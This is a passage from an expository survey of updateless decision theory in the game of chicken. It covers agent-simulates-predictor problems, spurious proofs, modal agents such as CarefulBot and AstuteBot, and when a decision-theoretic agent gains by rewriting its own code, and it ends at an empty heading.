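
A UDT 1.1 agent ignores its observations when it chooses a policy, but it still uses the results of its calculations. Once the agent has computed that a human of this kind will go straight, the human goes straight in every world the agent considers, whichever policy it chooses. Its best policy is therefore to swerve.

How the UDT driver learns the human's move can therefore matter. Suppose its prior leaves that move open and allows it to depend on the UDT driver's policy. If the UDT driver then sees through the windscreen that the human won't turn, it still follows the policy that was best under its prior. If it instead learns this by simulating the human before it chooses a policy, the human's move is already settled when it chooses, and the human's strategy exploits this difference.

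One could argue that UDT has made no mistake, because a human who is certain to go straight is no different from the rock on the gas pedal. One commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant* treats the rock as an agent with the usual payoffs and no intelligence, to defend the idea that it can win. Another says the rock isn't necessary, because a human with poor judgment or slow reactions would have the same advantage.

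But the human in the number game isn't much like a rock, because the human's choice depends on the opponent. The post compares the human with DefectBot, a program that always makes the aggressive choice, which here means writing 2. The human, however, writes 2 only because the agent predicts well, and would write 1 against an opponent whose predictions were worse than chance. Similarly, in chicken, a human who came to believe that the UDT driver would go straight whatever the human did would swerve.

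In a simulation of the actual game, both the rock and the human go straight. To tell them apart, the UDT driver would have to simulate a second game in which its opponent expects it to go straight whatever happens. In that game, the rock would still go straight but the human would swerve.

The second simulation requires an account of what the human would have believed if UDT had been different. Soares and Fallenstein list this among the unsolved problems, saying that a satisfactory theory would have to explain how supposing a different policy affects agents that act on an imperfect model of UDT. The human's model is very imperfect because it is only a rumor about predictive power. If the rumor would have been the same whatever UDT did, the human is effectively a rock. If it is accurate because people have understood how UDT behaves, then UDT's policy does influence the human's move, but the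 simulation doesn't show that influence.

### Is the problem fair?

Some people question whether this failure should count against UDT. No decision theory can do well on every problem, because someone can always devise a problem that punishes a particular theory. The opening post of *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* describes one that punishes every agent except an "alphabetical decision theorist". Following the paper on functional decision theory, the post says Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent decides, not how it decides. In agent simulates predictor, how the agent decides seems to matter, because the predictor can reliably predict only agents below a certain level of complexity.

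A commenter who has defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT agrees that this problem fits none of them. Another commenter thinks it looks fair if we imagine a long series of such games. In that series, the predictor would learn from earlier rounds, as a logical inductor does, and come to predict any agent that sticks to a policy, whatever its source code. An agent that kept taking one box would eventually find it full.

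The number game and chicken seem easier to defend as fair. The human goes straight because the UDT driver swerves whenever it foresees "straight". The human would do the same against any agent that responded this way, whatever its internal workings, and the UDT driver could in principle have had a different pattern of behavior.

People in the thread disagree about whether the losses from changing the pattern would outweigh the gains. The original poster suspects that an agent that does well on these problems must do badly on others. A commenter replies that an agent could first work out what kind of problem it faces and then use whichever decision theory suits it. This reply is less convincing in chicken, because working out what kind of opponent it faces may require the UDT driver to do the same calculation that puts it at a disadvantage.

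### Refusing to write 1

An obvious objection to the number game story is that an ideal UDT agent would never write 1 in reply to a 9. UDT is supposed to choose the best policy, and giving way to anyone who demands $9 looks like a poor one. If the agent always wrote 5, a human who knew this would write 5 too, and the agent would earn $5 instead of $1.

Some share d of humans may write 9 whatever they believe about the agent. Suppose the rest know the agent's policy and make their best reply to it. An agent that gives way earns $1 from everyone, because everyone writes 9. An agent that always writes 5 earns 5(1 − d) on average, which is more than $1 if d is below 80 percent. But the same reasoning favors always writing 9, which earns 9(1 − d). An agent that applies UDT consistently would therefore write 9, as the human did, rather than settle for an equal split if it expected the human to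 give way.

The case for refusing is much weaker in chicken because a crash is so bad. As with the earlier best responders and immovable drivers, always going straight is better than giving way only if fewer than 2/11 of opponents, about 18 percent, will go straight regardless. That share includes humans who would have swerved if they had known about the UDT driver's policy but never heard about it.

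The agent has simulated the human and found that the human writes 9, so it can now earn something only by writing 1. Refusing to write 1 makes sense only if the agent disregards this result and evaluates its policies with the probabilities it had before running the simulation, when it was still possible that the human would write a lower number. Choosing a policy as if one had not yet learned the results of certain calculations is called logical updatelessness.

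The agent can't ignore all its calculations, because it needs some of them to understand the rules and compare payoffs. It has to choose which results to ignore, and the formula for UDT 1.1 doesn't specify how. If it ignores too few, the human beats it, but if it ignores too many, they may include one showing that the other car has a rock on the gas pedal.

### Simulating only some of the time

A UDT driver could also avoid the problem by simulating only some of its opponents. The human goes straight only if the chance of being simulated is above 9/11 (about 82 percent), so the driver could simulate a random 80 percent of its opponents and go straight against the rest. A human who knows this policy swerves, because swerving gets −1 and going straight averages −1.2.

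Against an immovable driver, the same policy swerves four times in five and crashes once, for an average of −2.8. If a share m of opponents are immovable and the rest are humans who know the policy, the UDT driver's overall average is

(1 − m) − 2.8m = 1 − 3.8m.

Suppose that one opponent in ten is immovable. The three policies then compare as follows:

| UDT driver's policy | What the humans do | UDT driver's average |
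|---|---|---|
| Always simulate and make the best reply | Go straight | −1 |
| Never simulate and go straight | Swerve | −0.1 |
| Simulate 80 percent of the time, otherwise go straight | Swerve | +0.62 |

Occasional simulation does best here because the UDT driver avoids most crashes with immovable drivers without giving the humans enough reason to go straight. It beats constant simulation unless more than half of the opponents are immovable. This works only if the humans know the rate but can't tell whether they are among the 80 percent. If they believe that a driver with so much computing power will surely use it, they will go straight, and one in five of them will crash into the UDT driver.

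The driver must also be able to skip a calculation. UDT 2 lets the agent decide whether to think further, a step that UDT 1.1 lacks. A commenter in *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* who says he came up with UDT 2 believes it handles agent simulates predictor better than UDT 1.1, though he had hoped for something more elegant.

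## What does UDT choose when it reasons by formal proof?

The formula for UDT selects the best policy but doesn't specify how an agent can work out what each policy would lead to. One way is to search for mathematical proofs. The agent knows its own code and its opponent's, and it looks for proofs of statements such as "if I go straight, I get +1". It can do this in Peano Arithmetic, the axioms for whole numbers that appeared in the formal versions of Newcomb's problem, because numbers can encode programs and their behavior.

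We can prove what a UDT agent that reasons by formal proof does in chicken, but some of the results depend on how the agent orders its search and breaks ties.

### Searching from the best outcome down

The algorithm works as follows:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst. In chicken these are +1, 0, −1 and −10.
2. Starting with the best outcome, take each policy in turn and look for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that choosing it yields that outcome.
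3. Return the first policy for which there is such a proof.
4. If no policy has one, move down to the next outcome and repeat.
5. If the list runs out, return a default policy fixed in advance.

In simultaneous chicken, the only policies are going straight and swerving. Against an opponent that always swerves, Peano Arithmetic proves that going straight yields +1, so the agent goes straight.

A search for a proof that doesn't exist could go on forever, so theorists usually give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether a statement has a proof. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues make the same simplification in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, and note that their methods also work for programs that only check proofs up to some length.

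### Spurious proofs

In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if Peano Arithmetic proves that an agent won't go straight, it also proves "if the agent goes straight, it gets −10", and the same statement with +1 or any other number. An agent that treats such a statement as a prediction of what would happen if it went straight can make a very bad choice.

Benson-Tilsen (2014) analyzes this problem in *UDT with Known Search Order*, using a version of UDT due to Slepnev. The agent finds one provable outcome for each action, then takes the action with the best outcome. In the standard example, the agent chooses between $5 and $10 and can end up taking the $5. The same thing can happen in chicken.

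Suppose the opponent always swerves, so going straight yields +1 and swerving yields 0. The agent looks for a proof that going straight yields −10 before it looks for a proof that going straight yields +1. For swerving, it first looks for a proof that the payoff is 0. The agent knows that it searches in this order. Suppose there were a proof that the agent swerves. Then there would also be a proof that going straight yields −10, since the agent never goes straight. The agent would find that proof first, compare −10 with 0, and swerve.

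We can formalize this argument in Peano Arithmetic, so Peano Arithmetic proves that if there is a proof that the agent swerves, then the agent swerves. By Löb's theorem, whenever Peano Arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X. It therefore proves that the agent swerves, and the agent does swerve, getting a draw against an opponent it could have beaten.

Each step is valid, and everything the agent proves is true. Its mistake is to treat "if I go straight, I get −10" as a description of what going straight would cause. Soares and Fallenstein point out a similar difficulty for EDT. In a fully known deterministic world, any action the agent won't take has probability zero, so the expected utility conditional on that action is undefined.

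### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a patch. Before looking at outcomes, the agent checks whether Peano Arithmetic proves that the agent won't take some action. If so, the agent immediately takes that action.

The agent goes straight if it finds a proof that it won't. People call this rule "playing chicken with the universe", but it has nothing to do with the other driver. If the axioms prove only true statements, there is no such proof, because the agent would respond to it by going straight and make a proven statement false. There is therefore also no spurious proof about what happens if the agent goes straight.

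Benson-Tilsen shows that an agent can get the same protection from its search order, by checking whether any action yields the best possible outcome before it checks for worse ones. The algorithm that works down from the best outcome already does this. In the example above, an agent that first checks whether going straight yields +1 finds a genuine proof that it does, and goes straight. For the simple agents in the paper, no other search order guarantees the best action in every problem.

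The patch has drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen says the agent appears to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that a UDT agent able to edit its code would keep the extra clause. The patch also doesn't carry over neatly to agents that use probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to something infinitesimal.

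### The highest provable lower bound

A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* proposed another version in 2019, while arguing that opponents can't exploit UDT for thinking longer:

UDT := argmax over a of max over u of □("UDT = a ⟹ utility ≥ u")

The box means "Peano Arithmetic proves that". For each action a, the agent finds the highest number u for which it can prove that taking a yields at least u. It then takes the action with the highest guarantee.

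UDT can avoid some crashes by looking for proofs of a minimum payoff instead of an exact one. Suppose the opponent goes straight if UDT does, and otherwise its move depends on a statement that Peano Arithmetic can't settle, even assuming that UDT swerves. An agent that looks for exact payoffs can't prove that swerving yields 0 or that it yields −1. It works down the list of payoffs to −10, finds a proof that going straight yields exactly that, and crashes. An agent that looks for minimum payoffs can prove that swerving yields at least −1, so it swerves.

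The formula also guards against spurious proofs of bad outcomes. If there were a proof that UDT won't go straight, there would be proofs that going straight yields at least −10, at least −1 and at least +1. UDT uses the highest of these lower bounds, so a low one can't deter it from going straight.

The formula doesn't specify which values of u to consider or what to do in a tie. For now, we assume that u must be one of the four payoffs and that UDT goes straight in a tie. In chicken, swerving always guarantees at least −1. Going straight guarantees +1 if Peano Arithmetic proves "if UDT goes straight, the opponent swerves", and only −10 otherwise. We call a proof of that statement a winning proof. So UDT goes straight if a winning proof exists and swerves if not.

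UDT never crashes, provided Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, because it goes straight only when there is a winning proof, and then the opponent does swerve. But this also means that UDT swerves against every opponent that goes straight, whatever the opponent's reason.

### Play against five opponents

The commenter claims to know how this version of UDT plays against several opponents. The derivations below are this reference's own.

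Against an immovable driver, a winning proof would also prove that UDT swerves. But if UDT had that proof, it would go straight, and Peano Arithmetic would have proved something false. So no winning proof exists, and UDT swerves and scores −1. Peano Arithmetic can't prove that UDT swerves here, even though UDT does swerve.

Against itself, UDT again needs a proof that it won't go straight, because identical programs make the same move. It can't have one, so both copies swerve and get 0. The commenter is right that UDT swerves here but can't prove that it will. The same holds for two separately written programs that follow this rule. A winning proof for either is a proof that they don't both go straight, so each has a winning proof exactly when the other does.

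The next opponent is the best responder from earlier, which swerves if UDT goes straight and goes straight if UDT swerves. UDT can prove directly from this definition that going straight gets +1, so it goes straight and gets that payoff.

A more demanding opponent swerves only if it is *provable* that UDT goes straight. UDT goes straight only when a winning proof exists, and Peano Arithmetic can check any such proof and so prove that UDT goes straight. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove in advance that if UDT goes straight, then it is provable that UDT goes straight, and so the opponent swerves. The proof of this conditional is a winning proof, so UDT goes straight, the opponent finds the proof that it does and swerves, and UDT gets +1.

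This result depends on the tie-breaking rule. Suppose UDT swerves in a tie instead. If there were a proof that UDT goes straight, "if UDT swerves, it gets at least +1" would also be provable, because its condition would be provably false. Both actions would then have a guarantee of +1, so UDT would swerve, contradicting the proof. Therefore, no such proof can exist. The opponent finds no proof and goes straight, while UDT swerves and gets −1.

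The commenter's claim that UDT beats this opponent is therefore true only if ties go to "straight". It also fails if u can be any number, because a proof that UDT goes straight would then also prove that swerving guarantees an arbitrarily high payoff. To win, the algorithm that works down from the best outcome must instead test "straight" before "swerve" at each outcome. Nesov's patch loses this game as well, because it makes the agent defy every proof about its own behavior, and this opponent needs such a proof before it will swerve. Another commenter in the thread says that an agent can miss a chance to exploit others by becoming too hard to predict.

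The last opponent tries to predict what UDT would do against a driver that always goes straight, and goes straight itself if it predicts that UDT would swerve. To do this, it has to consider the UDT program in a different game from the one they are actually playing. If its prediction is correct, it goes straight and UDT swerves for −1, as the commenter says.

But no proof in Peano Arithmetic gives the opponent that answer, so an opponent that goes straight only when it finds one will always swerve. UDT can't prove this, though, because it would have to prove that Peano Arithmetic has no proof of some statement. A system that could prove this about itself could also prove its own consistency (that it never proves a contradiction). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do that. UDT therefore swerves too, and the game is a draw.

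The table gives UDT's move and payoff under both tie-breaking rules, assuming that the last opponent correctly works out what UDT would do.

| Opponent | Ties go to "straight" | Ties go to "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Immovable driver | Swerves, −1 | Swerves, −1 |
| UDT itself | Swerves, 0 | Swerves, 0 |
| Swerves if UDT does not | Goes straight, +1 | Goes straight, +1 |
| Swerves if it is provable that UDT does not | Goes straight, +1 | Swerves, −1 |
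| Goes straight because UDT would yield to an immovable driver | Swerves, −1 | Swerves, −1 |

### A human who trusts the axioms

Another commenter in the thread asks what a human should do against this version of UDT, which has far more computing power and can simulate the human in its proofs. The commenter would go straight because UDT would foresee this and give way, which is also why the human in the number game writes 9.

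The commenter who proposed the formula would also go straight, but only because they assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, UDT might falsely prove that the human swerves, go straight, and crash into the human. The assumption makes the human, in the commenter's words, "better at predicting UDT than UDT is at predicting itself".

Suppose the human's decision to go straight is a finite computation that Peano Arithmetic can trace, so that Peano Arithmetic can prove the human goes straight. If there were also a winning proof, the two together would prove that UDT swerves. But a winning proof would make UDT go straight, and Peano Arithmetic could prove that too, so it would prove a contradiction. Therefore, if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, there is no winning proof, and UDT swerves, as the human predicted.

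UDT can follow every step of this argument but can't prove the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. LaVictoire and colleagues describe the same limitation in the prisoner's dilemma. Peano Arithmetic can't prove that it contains no proof that an always-defecting program cooperates, but PA+1, which adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, can.

The assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent affects what the human knows, but it isn't what makes UDT swerve. A reckless driver who had never heard of Peano Arithmetic would also get +1. The human doesn't need to be certain either, because the earlier threshold of 9/11 applies here too. Few mathematicians would put the chance that Peano Arithmetic is consistent anywhere near that low. The human would have more reason to doubt that the other car runs this program.

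The proposer then asks for a strategy that beats UDT without assuming its proof system is consistent. The strategy must also swerve against itself and not consider UDT apart from the game being played. The consistency condition is hard to make precise. A program could search Peano Arithmetic for a proof that "if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, the opponent swerves", and go straight if it found one. It would use no extra axiom but make the same moves as a program that searched PA+1 for a proof that the opponent swerves.

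The other commenter thinks UDT would need logical updatelessness, so that it could disregard even a proof that the opponent goes straight. The proposer replies that the formula already doesn't use proofs that utility equals a particular number, and the proposer isn't yet convinced that it should exclude any others. That restriction helps with spurious proofs but not against the human, because the proof that the human goes straight isn't spurious.

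### CarefulBot and stronger axioms

*Modal Chicken*, a LessWrong post, designs programs directly for chicken. These programs are modal agents, which base their moves on what they can prove about each other. Arbital's *Modal combat* defines a modal agent as a logical formula with a blank for the opponent's source code. To work out a match, one fills in the blank with the opponent's formula and evaluates the result. The formula must be "fully modalized", meaning it can mention the opponent's move only inside a claim about what is provable.

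A modal agent therefore can't be programmed to swerve exactly when its opponent doesn't, as a commenter on *Modal Chicken* points out. This restriction makes sense because two identical programs that followed such a rule would have to make opposite choices, even though identical programs always make the same choice.

The post begins with SwerveBot, which always swerves, and NerveBot, the immovable driver. It then introduces CarefulBot, which swerves if it can prove that its opponent goes straight, and otherwise goes straight. It therefore goes straight against SwerveBot and swerves against NerveBot. CarefulBot is the opponent in the table that swerves only if UDT provably does not.

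The post also wrongly claims that CarefulBot swerves against itself. To swerve, CarefulBot would need a proof that its twin goes straight. But its twin would then swerve too, so the proof's conclusion would be false. Two CarefulBots therefore go straight and crash, for −10 each. The post argues by contradiction, which requires inferring from "CarefulBot goes straight" that "it is provable that CarefulBot goes straight". That inference fails because CarefulBot goes straight when it *doesn't* find a proof, and Peano Arithmetic can't in general prove that a statement has no proof.

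The comments suggest renaming this program BoldBot and using the name CarefulBot for one that swerves unless it can prove that the opponent swerves. This new CarefulBot plays exactly like the lower-bound version of UDT when ties go to "straight". If UDT has a winning proof, it goes straight, and Peano Arithmetic can prove that it does. Combining that proof with the winning proof gives a proof that the opponent swerves. Conversely, any proof that the opponent swerves is also a winning proof. The commenter who proposed the formula summarizes its play in chicken as "swerve unless the opponent provably will", which is correct under this tie-breaking rule.

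One commenter on *Modal Chicken* gives the drivers different proof systems. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and each higher system does the same for the one below it. The commenter argues that when two of the renamed CarefulBots meet, the one with the stronger system goes straight and the other swerves. The stronger system assumes only that the weaker one is consistent, not, as the commenter says, that everything it proves is true, but consistency is enough for the argument to work. If the stronger driver goes straight, it has found a proof, and the weaker system can check that proof. The weaker system therefore can't also prove that the stronger driver swerves, unless it is inconsistent. The stronger driver can use this and Löb's theorem to prove that the weaker one swerves.

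So UDT using Peano Arithmetic (PA) would lose to a careful driver using PA+1, who is in roughly the same position as the human who trusts the axioms. If UDT also used PA+1, it would lose to a careful driver using PA+2.

With BoldBots, the driver with the weaker system wins instead. The commenter notices that the two cases are mirror images, with "swerve" and "straight" swapped, but is no longer sure of the proof. The repaired argument confirms the result. A BoldBot goes straight unless it can prove that its opponent will, and only the driver with the stronger system finds such a proof, so it swerves while the other goes straight. Whether stronger axioms help therefore depends on what a driver does when it has no proof.

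### AstuteBot

The post's most complicated program, AstuteBot, tries to win by making sure the opponent can predict its move. It goes straight if it can prove in PA+2 that (1) if it goes straight, PA+1 proves that it does, and (2) if PA+1 proves that it goes straight, the opponent swerves. Otherwise it swerves. A commenter found the definition too confusing to assess because the post's explanations in words don't match the formal conditions. The results below follow the explanations in words and use "CarefulBot" in the post's original sense.

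We can check programs like this mechanically by working out each agent's move at level 0, level 1, level 2 and so on. At every level, "X is provable" counts as true if X holds at all lower levels, so at level 0 everything counts as provable. For proofs in PA+1, we ignore level 0, and for proofs in PA+2, we ignore levels 0 and 1. Each agent's move eventually stops changing, and that final move is the one it makes. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses this method to extend modal agents to other games, and LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that computes matches between modal agents.

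For example, two of the post's CarefulBots both swerve at level 0, where each counts as having a proof that the other goes straight. At level 1 neither has that proof, because both swerved at level 0. Both go straight at level 1 and every later level, so they crash.

AstuteBot goes straight at levels 0, 1 and 2 whatever its opponent, because at those levels there is nothing to rule out the proof it needs. From level 3 onwards it depends on the opponent:

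| AstuteBot's opponent | AstuteBot's final move | Opponent's final move | AstuteBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwerveBot | Straight | Swerve | +1 |
| NerveBot | Swerve | Straight | −1 |
| CarefulBot, as the post defines it | Straight | Swerve | +1 |
| AstuteBot | Swerve | Swerve | 0 |

These are the results the post claims, so on this reading its conclusions about AstuteBot hold, even though its theorem about CarefulBot doesn't. AstuteBot beats CarefulBot for much the same reason as UDT does when ties go to "straight". AstuteBot goes straight only if it has found a proof. CarefulBot's axioms are strong enough to verify this, and CarefulBot then swerves. The post compares their match to the "agent simulates predictor" problem, but also allows that all of its content may be "nonsense".

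One limit of modal agents is that they are deterministic, so a single modal agent can't play chicken's mixed equilibrium by going straight a tenth of the time. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* adds agents that can choose among random strategies, and shows that every game between them has an equilibrium. But a commenter on that post calls modal combat "increasingly deprecated" and prefers to study decision theory with logical inductors, which assign probabilities to statements they haven't yet proved or refuted.

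## Can UDT gain by rewriting itself so that it never swerves?

Unlike the earlier drivers, a driver that can edit its own code could replace itself before the game with a program that always goes straight, the software version of throwing out the steering wheel. Doing this every time would be reckless, because some opponents never swerve. The sensible proposal is for the driver to do it whenever that would make the opponent swerve.

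The commenter who proposed the lower-bound formula replied in the same 2019 thread that this rule is "just UDT". Suppose the opponent is a best responder that correctly predicts the agent's move, whichever program produces it. A UDT driver that rewrites itself and goes straight gets +1, but so does one that keeps its code and goes straight, which UDT would do anyway. If going straight wouldn't make the opponent swerve, rewriting leads to a crash, so a driver following the rule wouldn't rewrite itself. The rule therefore never does better than UDT's own policy, as long as the opponent responds to what the agent will do and not to which program it is running.

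### When the opponent already has the code

CDT and UDT treat the chance to rewrite differently when it comes after the opponent has copied the agent's code. Suppose events happen in this order:

1. The opponent copies the agent's source code.
2. The agent gets one chance to rewrite itself into an immovable driver.
3. The opponent runs the copy, including the copy's own chance to rewrite itself, and finds out whether it would go straight.
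4. Both drive, and the opponent makes its best reply to what the copy did.

The opponent doesn't look at the agent again after step 1, so it can't see whether the agent has rewritten itself. But the copy is exact and faces the same choice, so the two will choose the same way.

A CDT agent treats the copy's choice as fixed, because nothing it does at step 2 can affect a copy made at step 1. Let q be the probability it assigns to the copy rewriting itself, and assume that a copy that keeps its code will swerve. The copy then goes straight with probability q, so by the usual threshold the agent should go straight, with or without a rewrite, only if q is below 0.1.

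At q = 0.5, the agent keeps its code and swerves. The copy does the same, the opponent goes straight, and the agent gets −1. An agent that started with q = 0.95 would rewrite itself and win, so here too a CDT agent's belief can be self-confirming.

A UDT agent treats the two choices as one because the same algorithm makes both. If it outputs "rewrite", the copy also becomes immovable, the opponent swerves, and the agent gets +1. If it outputs "keep the code and swerve", it gets −1. But it can also get +1 by keeping its code and going straight, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

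If steps 1 and 2 were swapped, CDT would also recommend rewriting. The opponent would then copy the new program, so rewriting would cause it to swerve, and the CDT agent would compare +1 with −1 just as the UDT agent does. The opponent predicts correctly in either order, but CDT has a reason to act on this only when the opponent copies the program after the rewrite.

### Retro-blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use a similar timeline in a problem they call retro-blackmail. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy artificial agent and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The agent can deactivate the virus only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher obtains the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself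 so that it would refuse to pay.

An agent that would take this chance is safe, because the researcher can predict this from the original code and so never releases the virus. A CDT agent declines. It reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on the original code, so its choice now can't change the prediction. If the original code would refuse to pay, there will be no blackmail and the rewrite is unnecessary. If it would pay, the virus will be released anyway, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that was certain of being blackmailed would even pay up to $49 million to stop someone else from installing the patch.

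The same thing happens in chicken. A CDT driver that is sure the copy will keep its code expects −10 if it rewrites itself and −1 if it doesn't, so it would give up almost 9 points to avoid becoming unable to swerve. But a CDT agent has a stronger reason not to rewrite itself in the blackmail case. Refusing to pay never gains the agent anything once the prediction is fixed, so no belief about the copy would make it prefer the patch. In chicken, going straight gains a point if the opponent is going to swerve, so a CDT driver will rewrite itself if it is confident enough that the opponent will swerve.

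An agent that chooses whole policies can still pay in retro-blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that picks the best policy instead of the best act but still considers only causal effects. An agent using this version refuses ordinary blackmail, where the prediction comes after the agent has settled its policy, but pays in the retro version because it treats the copy's behavior as independent of its own. A UDT agent refuses because it treats its own behavior and the copy's as a single choice, as it does in chicken.

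### What CDT would rewrite itself into

Retro-blackmail is a counterexample to the claim, sometimes made, that CDT becomes UDT once it has made every commitment it wants to make. Soares and Fallenstein explain what CDT would become instead.

In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the agent can rewrite itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and the copies play at time 4. At time 1, CDT recommends becoming a program that cooperates with its copy, because both copies will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. At time 3, CDT recommends no change, because each copy now treats the other's choice as independent. The agent's preferences are the same at both times, but its choice at time 3 can cause less than its choice at time 1 could.

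An agent that foresees this will try to prevent it. So at any time t, CDT recommends becoming an agent that always does whatever would have had the best causal effects if chosen at t. Such an agent does well against predictors who first examine it after t, but no better than before against those who already had its code.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* gives the resulting agent that name and describes how the agent handles Newcomb's problem. Son of CDT takes only the opaque box if the predictor examined its own code, but takes both if the predictor examined the CDT agent that wrote it. Any program it writes keeps the same cutoff date.

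Suppose a CDT driver in a game of chicken rewrites itself in this way at noon. If a best responder reads the new code at one o'clock, the driver goes straight, the best responder swerves, and the driver gets +1. But suppose another best responder copied the old code at eleven and has worked out what the driver would turn into. Against this opponent, the driver still treats the opponent's move as fixed and swerves unless it is at least 90 percent confident that the opponent will swerve.

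Starting from EDT gives a different result. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* compares Son of CDT and Son of EDT in a counterfactual mugging where Omega made its prediction before the agent became updateless. Son of CDT refuses to pay, because becoming updateless can't have caused an earlier prediction. Son of EDT can still pay, because becoming updateless is evidence about what Omega predicted. By the same reasoning, an EDT driver would rewrite itself in the copied-code game, since its own rewrite is strong evidence that the copy rewrites too. The post adds that neither kind of rewriting gives an agent a reason to pay if Omega approaches it before it rewrites itself.

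The cutoff may not matter much for people. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests committing as early as possible to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It argues that this gives the same practical advice as FDT, because hardly anyone has an enemy who modeled their earlier self accurately enough to exploit the difference. That seems right for a human driver with a reputation, but it is less reassuring for a program, because anyone who kept the original file can still run it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that such a person could deliberately create a problem that began in the agent's past.

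A defender of CDT might say that these losses reflect a lack of opportunity, not a bad theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend standard decision theory this way, arguing that disasters that happen only to agents who can't bind themselves don't count against it. Meacham (2010) rejects this argument in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Even if it were sound, it would be of limited use here, because the agent in the copied-code game can bind itself, and refusing can be the correct choice under CDT.

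### When updateless agents leave their code alone

The claim that rewriting "is just UDT" has a more formal counterpart in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which studies when an agent has no motive to change its own decision procedure. In the paper's terms, an agent's properties "tile" if they persist because the agent has no motive to change them.

In Demski and colleagues' model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a particular way to some later observation. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, if a robot can alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to. Given any policy that involves rewriting, we can replace each self-modifying action with its counterpart and write the forced responses directly into the policy. The resulting "effective policy"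 produces the same outward behavior without any rewriting.

If an agent's expected utility depends only on its effective policy (the fairness assumption), then UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting, because any such policy has an effective policy that is worth exactly as much. In chicken, the effective policy of "rewrite yourself into an immovable driver" is "pretend to rewrite yourself, then go straight". The theorem shows that UDT 1.1 has nothing to gain by rewriting itself, but doesn't rule out that it will.

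Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes every decision in a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee. A realistic agent would have to do new thinking when it reached the road. They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time.

A UDT 1.0 driver that gets a chance to rewrite itself has to estimate what it would otherwise do on the road. If it expects to swerve, it values keeping its code at −1 and rewriting at +1, so it rewrites. A second theorem rules out such cases with the assumption that the agent's separate choices always fit together. Demski and colleagues say the resulting self-trust comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

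Their third theorem gives the agent a better reason to trust itself. It assumes the agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, but not which action UDT 1.0 will choose. In chicken, the driver would know that on the road it will again ask what follows if its algorithm outputs "straight". The answer is +1 against an accurate best responder, so the driver can wait until then to decide.

This theorem needs other strong assumptions. Each rewrite must change only one response and must not force further rewrites. The agent must also value its best later action correctly, or at least not undervalue it, before knowing which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed follow-up, claims to relax this requirement by allowing an error whose average shrinks to zero as the agent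 learns.

The 2025 model also assumes that rewriting always works and that the agent knows exactly what it will change. Demski reports in *Understanding Trust project update* that a later paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops this assumption. In that paper, the agent can assign any action some chance of disrupting its computation.

### When rewriting does help

The fairness assumption fails if the opponent can understand the new program but not the old one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) makes a similar assumption, that what an agent expects to observe next doesn't depend on whether it has modified itself. The paper treats this as reasonable if the environment has no access to the agent's internals, but an opponent that reads source code does have access.

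A UDT program might weigh up millions of possible worlds before it moves, and an opponent could easily misjudge the result. Suppose the opponent predicts such a program correctly 80 percent of the time. Going straight requires an accuracy above 5/6, so the UDT driver swerves and averages −0.8. If it can instead replace itself with a one-line program that always goes straight, and the opponent reads that program before moving, the opponent swerves and the driver gets +1, a gain of 1.8. Even if the opponent understands the new program only with probability r, rewriting averages 11r − 10, which is better than −0.8 when r is above about 0.84.

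UDT recommends rewriting in this case. A policy can assign "rewrite yourself" to an observation just as it can assign "swerve", and here the policy that assigns "rewrite yourself" has the highest expected utility. Likewise, a UDT driver whose intentions are hard to read has as much reason as any other driver to throw out the steering wheel.

The proof-based version of UDT gives a more exact example. When ties went to "swerve", it got −1 against the opponent that swerves only if it can prove that UDT goes straight, because there was no such proof. Suppose UDT can first rewrite itself as NerveBot, the program that always goes straight, and the opponent then examines the resulting program. Peano Arithmetic easily proves that NerveBot goes straight, so UDT can prove that rewriting gets +1. It can't prove that swerving gets +1, because it would then swerve and get at most 0. Going straight without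 rewriting doesn't get +1, because the opponent can't prove that UDT will do it. UDT therefore rewrites itself and gets +1.

Rewriting can also help if the agent expects its later reasoning to depart from the policy it now prefers. Not every plan needs this protection. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* says that in the vast majority of cases, either the agent learns nothing relevant between forming an intention and acting on it, or the earlier decision already determines what the agent will do. UDT 1.1 is supposed to settle its behavior in advance, but an actual program might not, because it has a fault or keeps calculating.

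The UDT driver that simulates a human and then gives way is an example of the second problem. Before running the simulation, the driver can foresee that it will show the human going straight, and that the driver will then swerve and get −1. If the driver makes itself immovable first, and the human finds out in time, the human swerves and the driver gets +1. The earlier limit of 2/11 on immovable opponents still applies, and humans who never hear about the rewrite count towards it.

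### When rewriting backfires

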